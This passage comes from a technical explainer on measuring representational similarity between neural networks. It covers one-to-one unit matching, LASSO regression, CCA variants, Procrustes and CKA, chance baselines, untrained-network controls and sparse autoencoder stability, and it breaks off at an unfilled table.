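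Newer networks show a similar range. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues compared networks trained from different random seeds, computing one-to-one scores for every convolutional layer of four architectures. Scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 across the layers of ResNet18 and from 0.29 to 0.80 across those of VGG19. They were highest in the earliest layers and tended to fall with depth. They also dropped when the researchers replaced one network's units with random mixtures of those units, which suggests that individual units are meaningful to some degree.

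Pairing units by how active they are is unreliable, because units at the same activity rank in different networks often detect different things. Li and colleagues found that the average activations in a layer, sorted from highest to lowest, form nearly the same curve in all four networks. But the two most active first-layer units in Net1 respond to uniform patches of black or light blue, and none of the eight most active units in Net2 or Net3 do. The most active edge detector is horizontal in Net1 and Net4 and vertical in Net2 and Net3. Similar activation curves are therefore weak evidence of shared features.

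### Predicting a unit from several others

A unit without a close partner may still correspond to a combination of units in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit in Net2 from a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of Net1. They scaled all units to the same variance and chose the weights to minimise

squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

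The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so each prediction uses fewer units as λ increases. A regression with this penalty is called a LASSO regression. One-to-one matching is the extreme case in which each prediction uses a single unit and no two predictions share one. The average errors for four of the six penalties were as follows.

| Layer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 |
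| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.172 | 0.484 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.392 | 0.518 |
| 3 | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.462 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.489 |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.478 |

In the first two layers, raising λ to 0.001 hardly increased the error, even though most weights were zero. With λ at about 0.0025, first-layer predictions used an average of only 4.7 of 96 units, with an error of 0.235. Second-layer predictions used an average of 2.5 of 256 units at λ = 0.001. Li and colleagues concluded that some features in these layers sit in single units that training reproduces each time, while others are spread over a few units.

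The sparse predictions are about as good as the dense ones, but both may still be poor. Under the heaviest penalties, which should push nearly all weights to zero, the error is close to 0.5 in every layer. If 0.5 is roughly the error of a prediction that uses no information, the predictions from 4.7 units in the first layer leave nearly half of the variance unexplained, and those from 2.5 units in the second layer leave almost four fifths.

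Li and colleagues drew no strong conclusions about layers 3 to 5, because the errors were high even without a penalty and they didn't know whether the features or the fitting procedure caused this. The table gives some reason to suspect the fitting procedure. A regression without a penalty should have the lowest possible error on the images used to fit it, yet in every layer a λ of 0.0001 gave a lower one. The fits ran for 4,500 steps and had probably not converged, so the true errors may be lower in all five layers.

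They then used two methods to find groups of corresponding units. In the first layer, they used the regression weights to repeatedly merge the two most strongly connected units or groups, until all 192 units were in one cluster. Most of the smallest clusters contained one unit from each network, and some larger ones contained four from each. They also applied spectral clustering to the units of all five convolutional layers, using correlations within and between the networks. One resulting group in the second layer had four units from Net1 and three from Net2, all of which responded to green objects.

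Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the units that span them. A *subspace* is the set of all weighted sums of a group of units. Two groups span the same subspace if every unit in either group is a weighted sum of the units in the other. The green-object detectors fit this description loosely, but similar preferred images don't prove that a group of four units and a group of three span the same subspace. The regression errors suggest that any overlap is partial.

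### Six units against five, or a missing feature

Some units have a much lower correlation under one-to-one matching than under semi-matching. Li and colleagues suggested that this is because the networks may use different numbers of units for the same subspace. If Net1 covers human faces with six units and Net2 covers them with five, one of the six must be matched with an almost unrelated unit, even though Net2 encodes everything that the Net1 unit encodes. Alternatively, Net2 may lack the feature. The two explanations predict different results, as some idealised cases show. Where a case involves a mixture of the other network's units, those units are uncorrelated and have equal weight.

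| Unit in network A | Best single correlation | One-to-one correlation | Variance explained by regression on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of one unit in B | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Mixture of two units in B that have better partners | 0.71 | about 0 | 100% |
| Mixture of 16 units in B | 0.25 | 0.25 or less | 100% |
| Feature absent from B | about 0 | about 0 | about 0% |

A large gap between the two kinds of matching therefore suggests that several units overlap with the same partner. A low semi-matching correlation is ambiguous, because the feature may be missing or spread over many units, and only the regression can distinguish the two cases. For example, an equal mixture of just five units correlates at 0.45 with each of them, so it would count as unmatched at the 0.5 threshold.

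By this standard, the AlexNet results support both explanations for some units. The gaps in the sorted curve and the clusters with unequal numbers of units are what one would expect if one network used six units to represent what the other represents with five. But a shortage of partners can't explain why 17% of first-layer units have no correlation above 0.5, because semi-matching lets any number of units share a partner. These units either combine several units of the other network or encode something it lacks. Some of the spectral clusters also contained units from only one network, which suggests that the other network lacks those features. Li and colleagues thought that some features are rare and not always learned. The published regression errors are averages over whole layers, so they don't show how well the regression predicted the unmatched units.

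Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, tested the idea of shared subspaces more directly. They call two groups of units a match if every unit in either group is close to some weighted sum of the units in the other. "Close" means that the prediction error is at most a fraction ε of the length of the unit's activation vector, the list of its activations over the images. To find the largest match in a layer, they started with all units of both networks, removed any that the other network's units could not predict this closely, and repeated this with the remaining units until there were none left to remove. A six-against-five overlap would appear as a match between a group of six and a group of five.

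Wang and colleagues applied the test to VGG and ResNet networks that differed only in random seed. In most convolutional layers, very few units survived, and in deep networks the share was almost zero. The share was higher in layers near the input and, in most cases, in layers near the output. They attribute this to the networks sharing the same input images and the same output labels. Even in these layers they found very few small matching groups, which counts against the idea that the networks consist largely of small shared subspaces.

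The test is strict, however. With ε = 0.5, a prediction must capture at least 75% of a unit's squared activation, and the sparse regressions in AlexNet's first layer would on average fall short of that. Removing a unit also leaves fewer units to predict the others, so one poorly matched unit can cause several more to drop out. Two networks can therefore have near-zero matches even when their features partly overlap a good deal. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the networks really learn different representations or whether subspace matching is a poor measure of similarity.

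In two ResNet-18 networks that differed only in seed, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla found that units with good partners had similar preferred images in both networks, while units that partial matching left out had different ones. This confirms that the left-out units lack a single counterpart, but their features could still be spread over many units in the other network. To test this for a particular unit, one would have to regress its responses on the whole layer of the other network and check the predictions on images not used for the fit.

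## Comparing directions and subspaces instead of single units

Matching units one by one can fail badly even when neither network lacks anything the other has. Suppose a layer in network A has two uncorrelated units, each with a variance of 1, and the same layer in network B has these two:

B1 = (A1 + A2)/√2

B2 = (A2 − A1)/√2

On a plot of A1 against A2, B's axes are A's axes rotated by 45 degrees. No entry in the between-network correlation matrix exceeds 0.71 in absolute value.

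| | B1 | B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A1** | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| **A2** | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Yet the two layers carry the same information, because A1 = (B1 − B2)/√2 and A2 = (B1 + B2)/√2. The next layer could compute any weighted sum of A's units from B's units instead, using different weights.

Several measures compare whole layers instead of single units, and they differ mainly in which changes to a layer they ignore. An *orthogonal* transformation rotates or reflects a layer's representation, keeping the distance between any two images' representations the same. Reordering units is a special case. An *invertible linear* transformation is any reversible linear mixing of the units, so it can also stretch some directions and squeeze others.

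In the formulas below, X and Y are the tables of activations for A and B, respectively, over the same images, with each unit's mean subtracted. ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries in X.

### Linear regression

The simplest measure extends the regressions that Li and colleagues ran on AlexNet. It predicts every unit in A from a weighted sum of B's units, this time without a penalty on the weights, and reports the share of A's total variance that the predictions capture:

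R² = 1 − (smallest possible ‖X − YW‖²) / ‖X‖²

W is the weight matrix. In the rotated example, R² is 1. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the predicting layer leaves R² the same, because W can undo it. Transforming the predicted layer this way can change R², because units with larger variance count for more there.

The score depends on the direction of prediction. If B encodes everything in A and much more, predicting A from B gives a score of 1, but predicting B from A may give a low score, so both scores are worth reporting. Regression can also miss differences in how much of each network's variance a feature accounts for. A feature that accounts for half of A's variance and a thousandth of B's is still perfectly predictable from B, given a large enough weight.

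### Canonical correlation analysis and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats both networks alike. It works as follows.

1. Find the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that have the highest correlation with each other. Call this correlation ρ₁.
2. Find the next such pair, with the restriction that each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier sum from its own network. This gives ρ₂.
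3. Continue until the narrower layer, with p units, has no directions left.

The usual score is the mean, (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ)/p, though some studies average the squares. In the rotated example, both correlations are 1.

An invertible linear transformation of either layer doesn't change the CCA score. For layers of equal width, a score of 1 means that the units of both span the same subspace. But CCA weights each pair of directions equally, however little variance it carries, so two networks that match in every important direction can still get a low score if they differ in many directions that hardly vary.

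CCA is also unreliable with too few images. If a layer has at least as many units as there are probe images, some weighted sum of its units can usually reproduce any pattern of activations over those images, so CCA finds perfect correlations even between layers that have nothing in common. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that any measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations must give the same score to every layer whose weighted sums can reproduce any pattern in this way. Comparing one of AlexNet's 4,096-unit layers would therefore require many more than 4,096 images. Regression has the same problem when the layer used for prediction has too many units, but testing the predictions on held-out images exposes it.

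In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) removed weak directions before comparing layers, arguing that many of them are mostly noise. Their method, singular vector CCA, keeps each layer's leading principal components, usually enough to account for 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on those. The score is again the mean correlation.

Their experiments also support comparing directions rather than single units. They trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and used SVCCA to find directions shared by the networks' 512-unit fully connected layers. Restricting the layer to the first 25 of these directions left accuracy nearly unchanged. Accuracy was much lower when they kept 25 units instead, whether they chose them at random or took the most active. Each direction was also spread over several units, since even 100 well-chosen units could not match the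 accuracy of the first 20 directions.

SVCCA still gives equal weight to every direction above the threshold. It also loses some of CCA's invariance to scale, because rescaling a unit can change which principal components are kept.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the cut-off with weights. Projection-weighted CCA is a weighted mean of the canonical correlations:

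score = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ lists the values of the i-th canonical direction over the images, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ lists the values of unit j over the same images. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A direction therefore gets a large weight if it contributes a lot to many units.

The weights come from only one of the two networks, and they depend on how its features align with its units. If two uncorrelated units have lists of length 1, a direction that coincides with one of them has a weight of 1, while a direction halfway between them has a weight of 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, although the two directions have the same variance. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the correlations and the products in αᵢ removes this dependence on alignment and turns the score into the R² of linear regression.

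### Orthogonal Procrustes

Procrustes analysis allows much less freedom than CCA. It looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings A's table as close as possible to B's:

minimise ‖Y − XQ‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

The condition prevents Q from stretching anything. Multiplying the transpose of X by Y gives a table of covariances between the two networks' units, up to a constant factor. A singular value decomposition factors this table into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ holds the non-negative singular values. The best Q is exactly UVᵀ. Dividing the sum of the singular values by ‖X‖ × ‖Y‖ turns the fit into a similarity between 0 and 1.

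The rotated example again scores 1, since turning A's axes by 45 degrees gives B exactly. The Procrustes score is unaffected by rotation, reflection and, in this normalised form, overall scaling. It requires layers of equal width, although one can add columns of zeros to the narrower table. It can't show whether two networks put a feature in the same single unit or spread it over different mixtures of units.

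### Linear centred kernel alignment

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the same between-network covariances, but squares them instead of looking for a map:

CKA = Σ cov(Aᵢ, Bⱼ)² / √(Σ cov(Aᵢ, Aⱼ)² × Σ cov(Bᵢ, Bⱼ)²)

Each sum runs over all pairs of units. In the rotated example, the four between-network covariances each have a magnitude of 0.71, so their squares add up to 2. Within each network, the two variances are 1 and the covariances are 0, so their squares also add up to 2. CKA is therefore 2/√(2 × 2) = 1.

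Comparing images instead of units gives the same number. Each network gets a table with an entry for every pair of images, calculated by multiplying the network's responses to the two images unit by unit and adding up the products. The tables are the same size even when the layers have different widths. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each treated as one long list, and ranks it among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. The "kernel" in CKA is the function that scores the similarity of two images. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a nonlinear kernel that can emphasize images close together, but it made little difference in most experiments.

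CKA is unaffected by rotation, reflection and overall scale, but it does depend on the scale of individual units. This can be a drawback, because a ReLU unit can be rescaled without changing what the network computes. If A has two uncorrelated units with a variance of 1, and B is identical except that the first unit's activations are ten times as large, CKA is 0.71, while CCA and regression both give 1. Standardising every unit beforehand would bring CKA back to 1, but it would also change which directions count as strong.

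Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless defend the sensitivity to scale. They argue that the scale of a direction affects training. Separately trained networks also have similar large principal components, so a measure that ignores scale discards something the networks share.

### How strong directions dominate a score

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion of a comparison. Suppose two networks share one direction, which has a variance of 10 in both. Each network also has ten other directions, each with a variance of 1, that are unrelated to anything in the other network.

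For CKA, the shared direction contributes 10² = 100 to the numerator and the unrelated directions contribute nothing. Within each network, the sum is 10² + 10 × 1² = 110. CKA is therefore 100/110, or about 0.91. For CCA, one canonical correlation is 1 and the other ten are 0, so the mean is 1/11, or about 0.09.

Now suppose the networks share the ten weak directions and differ in the strong one. The two scores change places.

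| Measure | Only the strong direction shared | Only the ten weak directions shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean CCA | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Regression R² | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Procrustes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The projection-weighted values assume that each direction is a separate unit and that CCA returns those same directions. SVCCA doesn't help at a 99% threshold, which keeps all the weak directions because each carries 5% of the variance. At a 50% threshold, SVCCA would keep only the strong direction, and the scores would be 1 and 0. Regression and Procrustes give the same score in both cases because the networks share half of their variance in each.

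A formula from Kornblith and colleagues explains the pattern. Let λᵢ be the variance of A's i-th principal component, κⱼ that of B's j-th, and rᵢⱼ the correlation between the two. Then

CKA = Σ λᵢκⱼrᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² × Σ κⱼ²)

Mean squared CCA is Σ rᵢⱼ² divided by the width of the narrower layer, where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between principal component i of one layer and principal component j of the other. CKA weights each rᵢⱼ² by the variances of the two components, so a direction with ten times the variance in both networks gets a hundred times the weight.

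Kornblith and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different starting weights and found that the networks shared mainly the directions with the largest variance. In the 64-unit pooling layer just before the output, the shared subspace had only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

A CKA of 0.9 is therefore evidence that two networks have similar strong features, but very weak evidence about the rest. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. If 25 directions are enough for nearly full accuracy, a measure that concentrates on a few directions may capture most of what the network uses for its task. But a detector for a rare object fires on few images, so it has little variance. To find out whether a second network has it too, it is better to test for that feature directly, with regression on held-out images, than to rely on CKA.

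### Finding the corresponding layer

Since the measures disagree so much, it would help to have a case with a known answer, and Kornblith and colleagues proposed one. If two networks differ only in their starting weights, each layer in one should be most similar to the corresponding layer in the other. They trained ten small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure picked the right layer. They also ran the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, recording activations at four places within each layer.

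| Measure | Correct layer, convolutional networks | Correct layer, transformers (range over four recording places) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean CCA | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |

The convolutional result did a lot to establish CKA, and SVCCA still performed poorly when its threshold was changed. The transformer result is less one-sided, because all the measures did reasonably well at most recording points and projection-weighted CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four. The convolutional layers varied in width, which may have distorted the scores of measures sensitive to it, whereas the transformer layers all had the same width. Researchers at EPFL have since warned that greater width relative to the number of samples can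 inflate similarity scores.

A measure that passes the test ranks layers sensibly, but its value may still misstate how similar the networks are. In the example with one strong shared direction, CKA could identify the right layer every time and still give a score of 0.91 to networks that differ in ten of their eleven directions.

### How much freedom is needed to align real networks

Kapoor and colleagues compared three increasingly flexible maps on the same networks to find the simplest one that aligns them. A permutation only reorders units, a Procrustes map also allows rotation and reflection, and a linear map allows any weighted sums of units. A high score from a permutation would mean the networks have similar individual units. If the score is high only when rotation is allowed, the networks have the same geometry, but in different combinations of units.

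They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The networks in each pair differed only in seed. For every convolutional layer, they fitted each map five times, holding out a different part of the images each time. They scored the maps by the correlation between one network's mapped activations and the other network's actual activations.

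Scores for all three maps fell with depth. Permutations scored lowest, rotations clearly higher, and linear maps only slightly higher than rotations. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that rotation and reflection account for most of what the networks share beyond matching units, while stretching adds little.

The order of the three maps is expected. Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation and every orthogonal transformation is linear, so a more flexible map can never do worse on the images used for the fit. The size of the gaps on held-out images is more informative. For a layer of 512 units, the linear map has 262,144 free parameters, about twice as many as a rotation, which makes it more prone to overfitting. This could account for part of the small gap between the linear map and the rotation.

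In the same paper, Kapoor and colleagues applied the three kinds of map to brain scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs. Linear maps did substantially better than rotations, and rotations did hardly better than soft matching. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the networks, which makes it less likely that the small gap in the networks is produced by the method itself.

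### Whether single units still matter

If rotation aligns networks so much better than reordering their units, individual units may have no special role, and training may produce the same subspace with arbitrary axes. Khosla and Williams call this the *arbitrary basis hypothesis*. The competing *convergent basis hypothesis* holds that separately trained networks tend to arrive at the same axes, so a unit in one network resembles a unit in the other more than it resembles a random mixture of units.

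One can test whether two networks share axes by randomly rotating the trained layer of one network and repeating the one-to-one matching. The matching score should fall if the axes were shared and stay about the same if they were arbitrary. CKA, CCA and Procrustes scores would not change, because these measures ignore rotation. Kapoor and colleagues used this test to find the drop in one-to-one scores. The ranges for ResNet18 on ImageNet were as follows.

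| Axes | Lowest score of any layer | Highest score of any layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original units | 0.202 | 0.721 |
| Randomly rotated | 0.154 | 0.581 |

The lowest and highest scores may come from different layers before and after rotation, so the differences between rows don't measure the drop in any particular layer. But both scores fell after rotation, which favours the convergent basis hypothesis. The mean score also fell for two ResNet50 networks trained without labels, so the effect doesn't require a classification task.

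A matching score of up to 0.581 remains after rotation removes the original axes, so most of the score can't be due to shared units. This is probably because a few strong directions carry much of the variance. Most random mixtures of units then contain a good deal of those directions, and they correlate with any unit in the other network that also contains them. A unit-matching score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for rotated units as a baseline.

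Khosla and Williams had earlier run a gradual version of the test, using soft matching on ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Similarity fell as they rotated the axes further. Unrotated axes also matched better than chance between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on different datasets. In 2024, Khosla, Williams, McDermott and Kanwisher extended the question to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*.

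*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reaches a different conclusion about convergence. It uses the matching score between two untrained networks as the baseline and finds that, by that standard, the units of separately trained networks are not aligned. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because rotation tests whether the trained units match better than mixtures of the same units, while the untrained baseline tests whether training improved the match. Two untrained networks can already match fairly well, since their early layers compute simple functions of the same pixels. Both results can hold if the trained units match better than rotated ones but no better than they did before training.

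The same paper distinguishes axes shared across networks from axes that matter within one network. In a convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it applies a random rotation inside a layer, just before the activation function, freezes that layer and retrains the others. The results show that the rotation affects the network, so its individual units matter, even if another training run would produce different ones. This makes sense in a ReLU network, because ReLU sets negative values to zero in each unit separately, and applying it to a mixture of two units gives a different result from mixing them afterward.

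Vision transformers are an exception to the rotation result. Kapoor and colleagues trained copies of the transformer ViT-B/16 from different seeds and compared their class tokens, the lists of numbers in which each layer gathers information from all parts of the image. Rotations again aligned the copies almost as well as linear maps did. But randomly rotating the axes made no statistically detectable difference to the matching score in any layer, on either ImageNet or CIFAR-100.

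The structure of a transformer may explain this. Each layer adds its results to the class token and reads from it through weighted sums. No activation function acts on the token's entries one at a time, so there is little to make a feature correspond to a single entry. The hidden units inside each block do pass through an activation function and might behave more like those of a convolutional network, but the experiment didn't cover them. For class tokens, a low unit-matching score is poor evidence that two transformers have learned different features, and Procrustes or regression is the better choice.

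## Telling learned similarity from chance and from image statistics

Networks can share features and still get a low matching score, as happens with class tokens. Chance, a few extreme images, the statistics of the images or the method of extracting features can also produce a high score when the networks have learned nothing in common. It makes sense to check for these causes in order of effort, starting with checks that need only saved activations, then moving to those that need untrained networks, repeated feature extraction or new probe images.

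### The best of many unrelated units

When a unit in network A has no counterpart in network B, its correlation with any particular unit of B is still rarely zero. Over n independent images, chance correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Semi-matching keeps the largest of them. If B offers p candidates, the largest is about

√(2 ln(p) / n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For one of AlexNet's 4,096-unit layers, this gives 0.13 with 1,000 images and 0.41 with 100. The number of images matters far more than the number of candidates. Doubling the layer to 8,192 units raises the 0.13 by less than 0.01, whereas halving the images to 500 raises it to 0.18.

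At this width the formula's estimate is about a tenth too high, which does no harm. But it can be far too low when units rarely fire, because the formula assumes that no unit gets most of its variance from a few images. Suppose each unit in both layers fires on just one image, chosen at random from 1,000. For any unit in A, there is then a 98% chance that at least one of B's 4,096 units fires on the same image, and the correlation between those two units is 1.

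### Shuffling the images

A *shuffled null* does not need that assumption. It shows what scores the same two tables of activations produce once nothing links them.

1. Leave network A's table as it is and put the rows of B's table in random order, keeping each row intact.
2. Repeat the whole matching, including the search for partners, and record the scores.
3. Do this many times and compare the real score with a high percentile of the shuffled ones, such as the 95th.

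Shuffling preserves each unit's own activations, rare or frequent, and the correlations among B's units. The search for partners has to be repeated after each shuffle. Shuffling only the pairs found by the real matching would produce scores around zero, because it would not account for the advantage of choosing the best of 4,096 candidates.

Mahner and colleagues needed such a null because their features can never be negatively related. They break down each network's table of similarities between images into 50 dimensions, each a list of non-negative weights, one per image. They compare two dimensions by the squared cosine of the angle between their lists. After one-to-one matching, a dimension's *universality score* is its average squared cosine with its matches in all the other networks. Unrelated dimensions can score well if they have nonzero weights on many images. Two dimensions that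 each have equal weights on a random half of the images and zeros elsewhere have a squared cosine of about 0.25, compared with about 0.0001 if each uses a random 1% of the images.

They therefore run 1,000 shuffles and take the 95th percentile, a, as the threshold for each dimension. A raw score s becomes

(s − a) / (1 − a)

and anything below zero counts as zero. With a threshold of 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 shrinks to 0.20.

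If the table has a row for every position in every image, one has to shuffle whole images rather than single rows, because neighbouring positions aren't independent. In an extreme case, a unit responds only to overall brightness and each image is evenly lit, so the unit's 784 activations within an image are all equal. A hundred images then give 78,400 rows but only 100 independent values, and chance correlations between unrelated units of this kind have a standard deviation of 0.1. Shuffling single rows would put the standard deviation at about 0.0036, and an unremarkable correlation of 0.15 would seem to be about 42 standard deviations from zero.

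Reordering whole images also keeps positions within them aligned. If two units both respond along the border of every image, regardless of its content, that agreement remains in the null, so it does not count as a match.

### Scoring partners on new images

The shuffled null shows how high a score to expect by chance, but chance still inflates the real score. Chen and Bonner removed this inflation in their one-to-one comparison by choosing partners on one set of images and scoring them on another. In the example with 1,000 images, the unit without a counterpart has a best correlation of about 0.13 on the images used to choose its partner and an average of zero on new ones. A large drop between the two sets indicates chance matches.

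The two sets must be independent for this to work. Positions from the same picture belong on the same side of the split, as do near-duplicates such as neighbouring video frames. Different photographs can also be too closely related for some claims. The collection used by Mahner and colleagues has 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object, so a random split would put most kinds on both sides. That is fine for a claim about those kinds of object, but a claim about new kinds needs a split by category.

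### A few dominant images

None of this catches an image that produces extreme activations in both networks. Suppose two networks each have 100 uncorrelated directions with variance 1 over 1,000 images, and no direction in one correlates with any direction in the other. Linear CKA is then 0, and a typical image has an activation vector of length 10. If one image instead has an activation of 173 along a single direction in each network, the variance along that direction rises to about 31, the two directions correlate at 0.97, and CKA rises to 0.85.

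Shuffling makes this result look reliable, because the extreme image is paired with itself in only one shuffle out of 1,000 and nearly all shuffled scores stay close to zero. Holding out images doesn't help much either if there are thirty such images, because the held-out set and the remaining set will both contain some of them.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found that in very wide and very deep networks, many consecutive layers can have almost the same representation, a pattern they call block structure. They traced it to a small group of dominant images that share a simple property, such as background colour. These images largely determine the first principal component of the representations. Dominant images can also lower the similarity score between two networks that are otherwise alike, because they can differ between seeds.

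One can find the problem by plotting the first principal component's value for every image and looking for a few points far from the rest. Another way is to leave out the 1% of images with the longest activation vectors and recalculate the score. In the example, dropping one image takes CKA from 0.85 back to 0. The agreement was real in a sense, since both networks do respond strongly to that image, but it isn't evidence that they respond similarly to the other 999.

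Some measures limit the influence of outlier images. Mahner and colleagues convert the distance between two images' representations into a similarity between 0 and 1, so an image very far from all the others has similarities close to 0 and can't dominate the similarity table.

### Untrained networks, pixels and noise

Networks that process the same pictures can share features without having learned them. Even random filters tend to respond differently to a plain sky and a dense hedge, so a direction that separates smooth pictures from busy ones can appear in any network.

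Chen and Bonner compared 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18, which had the same seeds as 20 trained copies. They used linear regression to predict each principal component from each of the other networks, and took the median correlation as the component's universality score. The scores of the 9,413 untrained components covered a wide range, and some components were present in all 20 networks. Chen and Bonner attribute these to image statistics alone, but the networks also had the same architecture, and this experiment can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the images.

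Mahner and colleagues used a more varied set of controls. They computed 50 dimensions for random numbers, for the first 50 principal components of the raw pixels, and for untrained versions of 79 architectures. They then scored each of these against their 162 networks. (One of the 162 is itself untrained, too few to matter.)

| Dimensions from | Scored against | Mean universality | Standard deviation |
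| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | Trained networks | 0.030 | 0.014 |
| Pixels | Trained networks | 0.031 | 0.027 |
| Untrained networks | Trained networks | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| Untrained networks | Each other | 0.223 | 0.117 |
| Trained networks | Each other | 0.196 | 0.112 |

The last two rows show that untrained networks agree with each other about as well as trained ones do, so a mean universality of 0.2 is not by itself evidence of learning. If the trained networks shared only what any network extracts from these images, the untrained networks would match them well. But in the third row, after subtracting the noise floor of 0.030 from both scores, the untrained networks' score against trained networks is only about a tenth of the trained networks' score against each other, which shows that training replaces one set of shared features with another.

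The pixel score is equally low, so the features that trained networks share are not simply the strongest patterns of light and dark in the photographs. This control is limited to weighted sums of pixels, so only the untrained networks test for other image properties, such as the amount of fine texture.

Random noise scores 0.030, which is oddly high. Mahner and colleagues explain that the average has to be positive because about 5% of comparisons pass a 95th-percentile threshold by chance, while the rest count as zero. But for those 5% to produce an average of 0.030, their adjusted scores would have to average 0.6, which is higher than the best score of any dimension in the study. Probably more than 5% of comparisons pass the threshold. Either way, the measured noise score is a safer baseline than zero.

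Untrained controls also help test claims about brains and behaviour. Among trained networks, universality correlates with how well a network predicts human judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76) and activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (0.74). Among untrained networks, the correlation is 0.06 for the macaque activity but still 0.67 for the human judgements, even though these networks predict the judgements hardly better than guessing. A link between shared features and human judgements can therefore arise without training, so the macaque result is better evidence of learned similarity. Similarly, in Chen and Bonner's brain scans of people, the components shared by untrained networks resembled brain responses much less than those shared by trained networks did.

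All of Mahner and colleagues' untrained controls come from the second-to-last layer. Early layers need their own untrained controls, because they may pass the other checks easily without having learned much. Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of convolutional networks before training and after each of the first ten passes through the training images. In the earliest layers, training changed the Procrustes score very little and sometimes lowered it. They attribute this to the simple functions that these layers compute even with random weights.

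An untrained baseline can also be misleadingly high. Kapoor and colleagues found that the class tokens of two untrained copies of a vision transformer seemed unusually similar. They attributed this to how the networks initialize their weights and encode position, rather than to any real similarity in how they represent images. Before using untrained activations as a baseline, it is worth checking that they vary from image to image.

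### How reliable is the feature extraction?

An unreliable extraction method makes networks look less similar than they are, whereas the errors so far mostly make them look too similar. Methods that search for features, including the one that Mahner and colleagues use, start from random numbers and can return different features from the same network. We can't expect full agreement between two networks when two runs on one network agree only partly.

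A *within-model ceiling*, the score a network gets when compared with itself, measures how reliable the extraction is. Mahner and colleagues ran their extraction five times per network and scored all ten pairs of runs as they scored pairs of different networks, with the same correction for chance. The ceiling ranged from 0.23 to 0.995, with a median of 0.84. The highest universality score of any dimension, 0.54, is 64% of that median, and the average score, 0.196, is less than a quarter of it, so unreliable extraction can't explain most of the disagreement between networks.

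A dimension's own ceiling is more informative than the median. A dimension that scores only 0.23 between runs on one network would likely score low across networks even if all of them had learned the feature. Mahner and colleagues also point out that their ceiling holds the network fixed. Retraining the network from a new seed as well would probably lower the ceiling, making the cross-network scores look better in comparison.

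The number of features extracted could also affect the result. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis with 10, 30, 100 and 200 dimensions instead of 50. The ranking of networks by average universality hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.93 for every number except 200.

### Sparse autoencoders and their seeds

Ceilings matter even more for *sparse autoencoders*, which researchers use to find features that are spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of one layer of a larger network. It learns a dictionary of directions, often many more than the layer has units, and rebuilds each activation vector h from a few of them:

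z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The columns of W₂ are the directions, and z holds a non-negative weight for each. The function σ sets most of these weights to zero. Training brings the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h.

The most detailed evidence on the reliability of sparse autoencoders comes from language models, not image networks. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model. All received the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Each learned a dictionary of 16,384 directions. A direction counted as recurring in another dictionary if its cosine similarity with at least one direction there was 0.7 or higher. On average, a direction recurred in about 75% of the other dictionaries.

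Gerasimov and colleagues call a direction stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The shares of stable and unstable directions depend on how the autoencoder limits the number of active directions. It can penalise large weights, keep a fixed number of the largest ones (TopK), or learn a separate threshold for each direction (JumpReLU).

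| Method | Active directions per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
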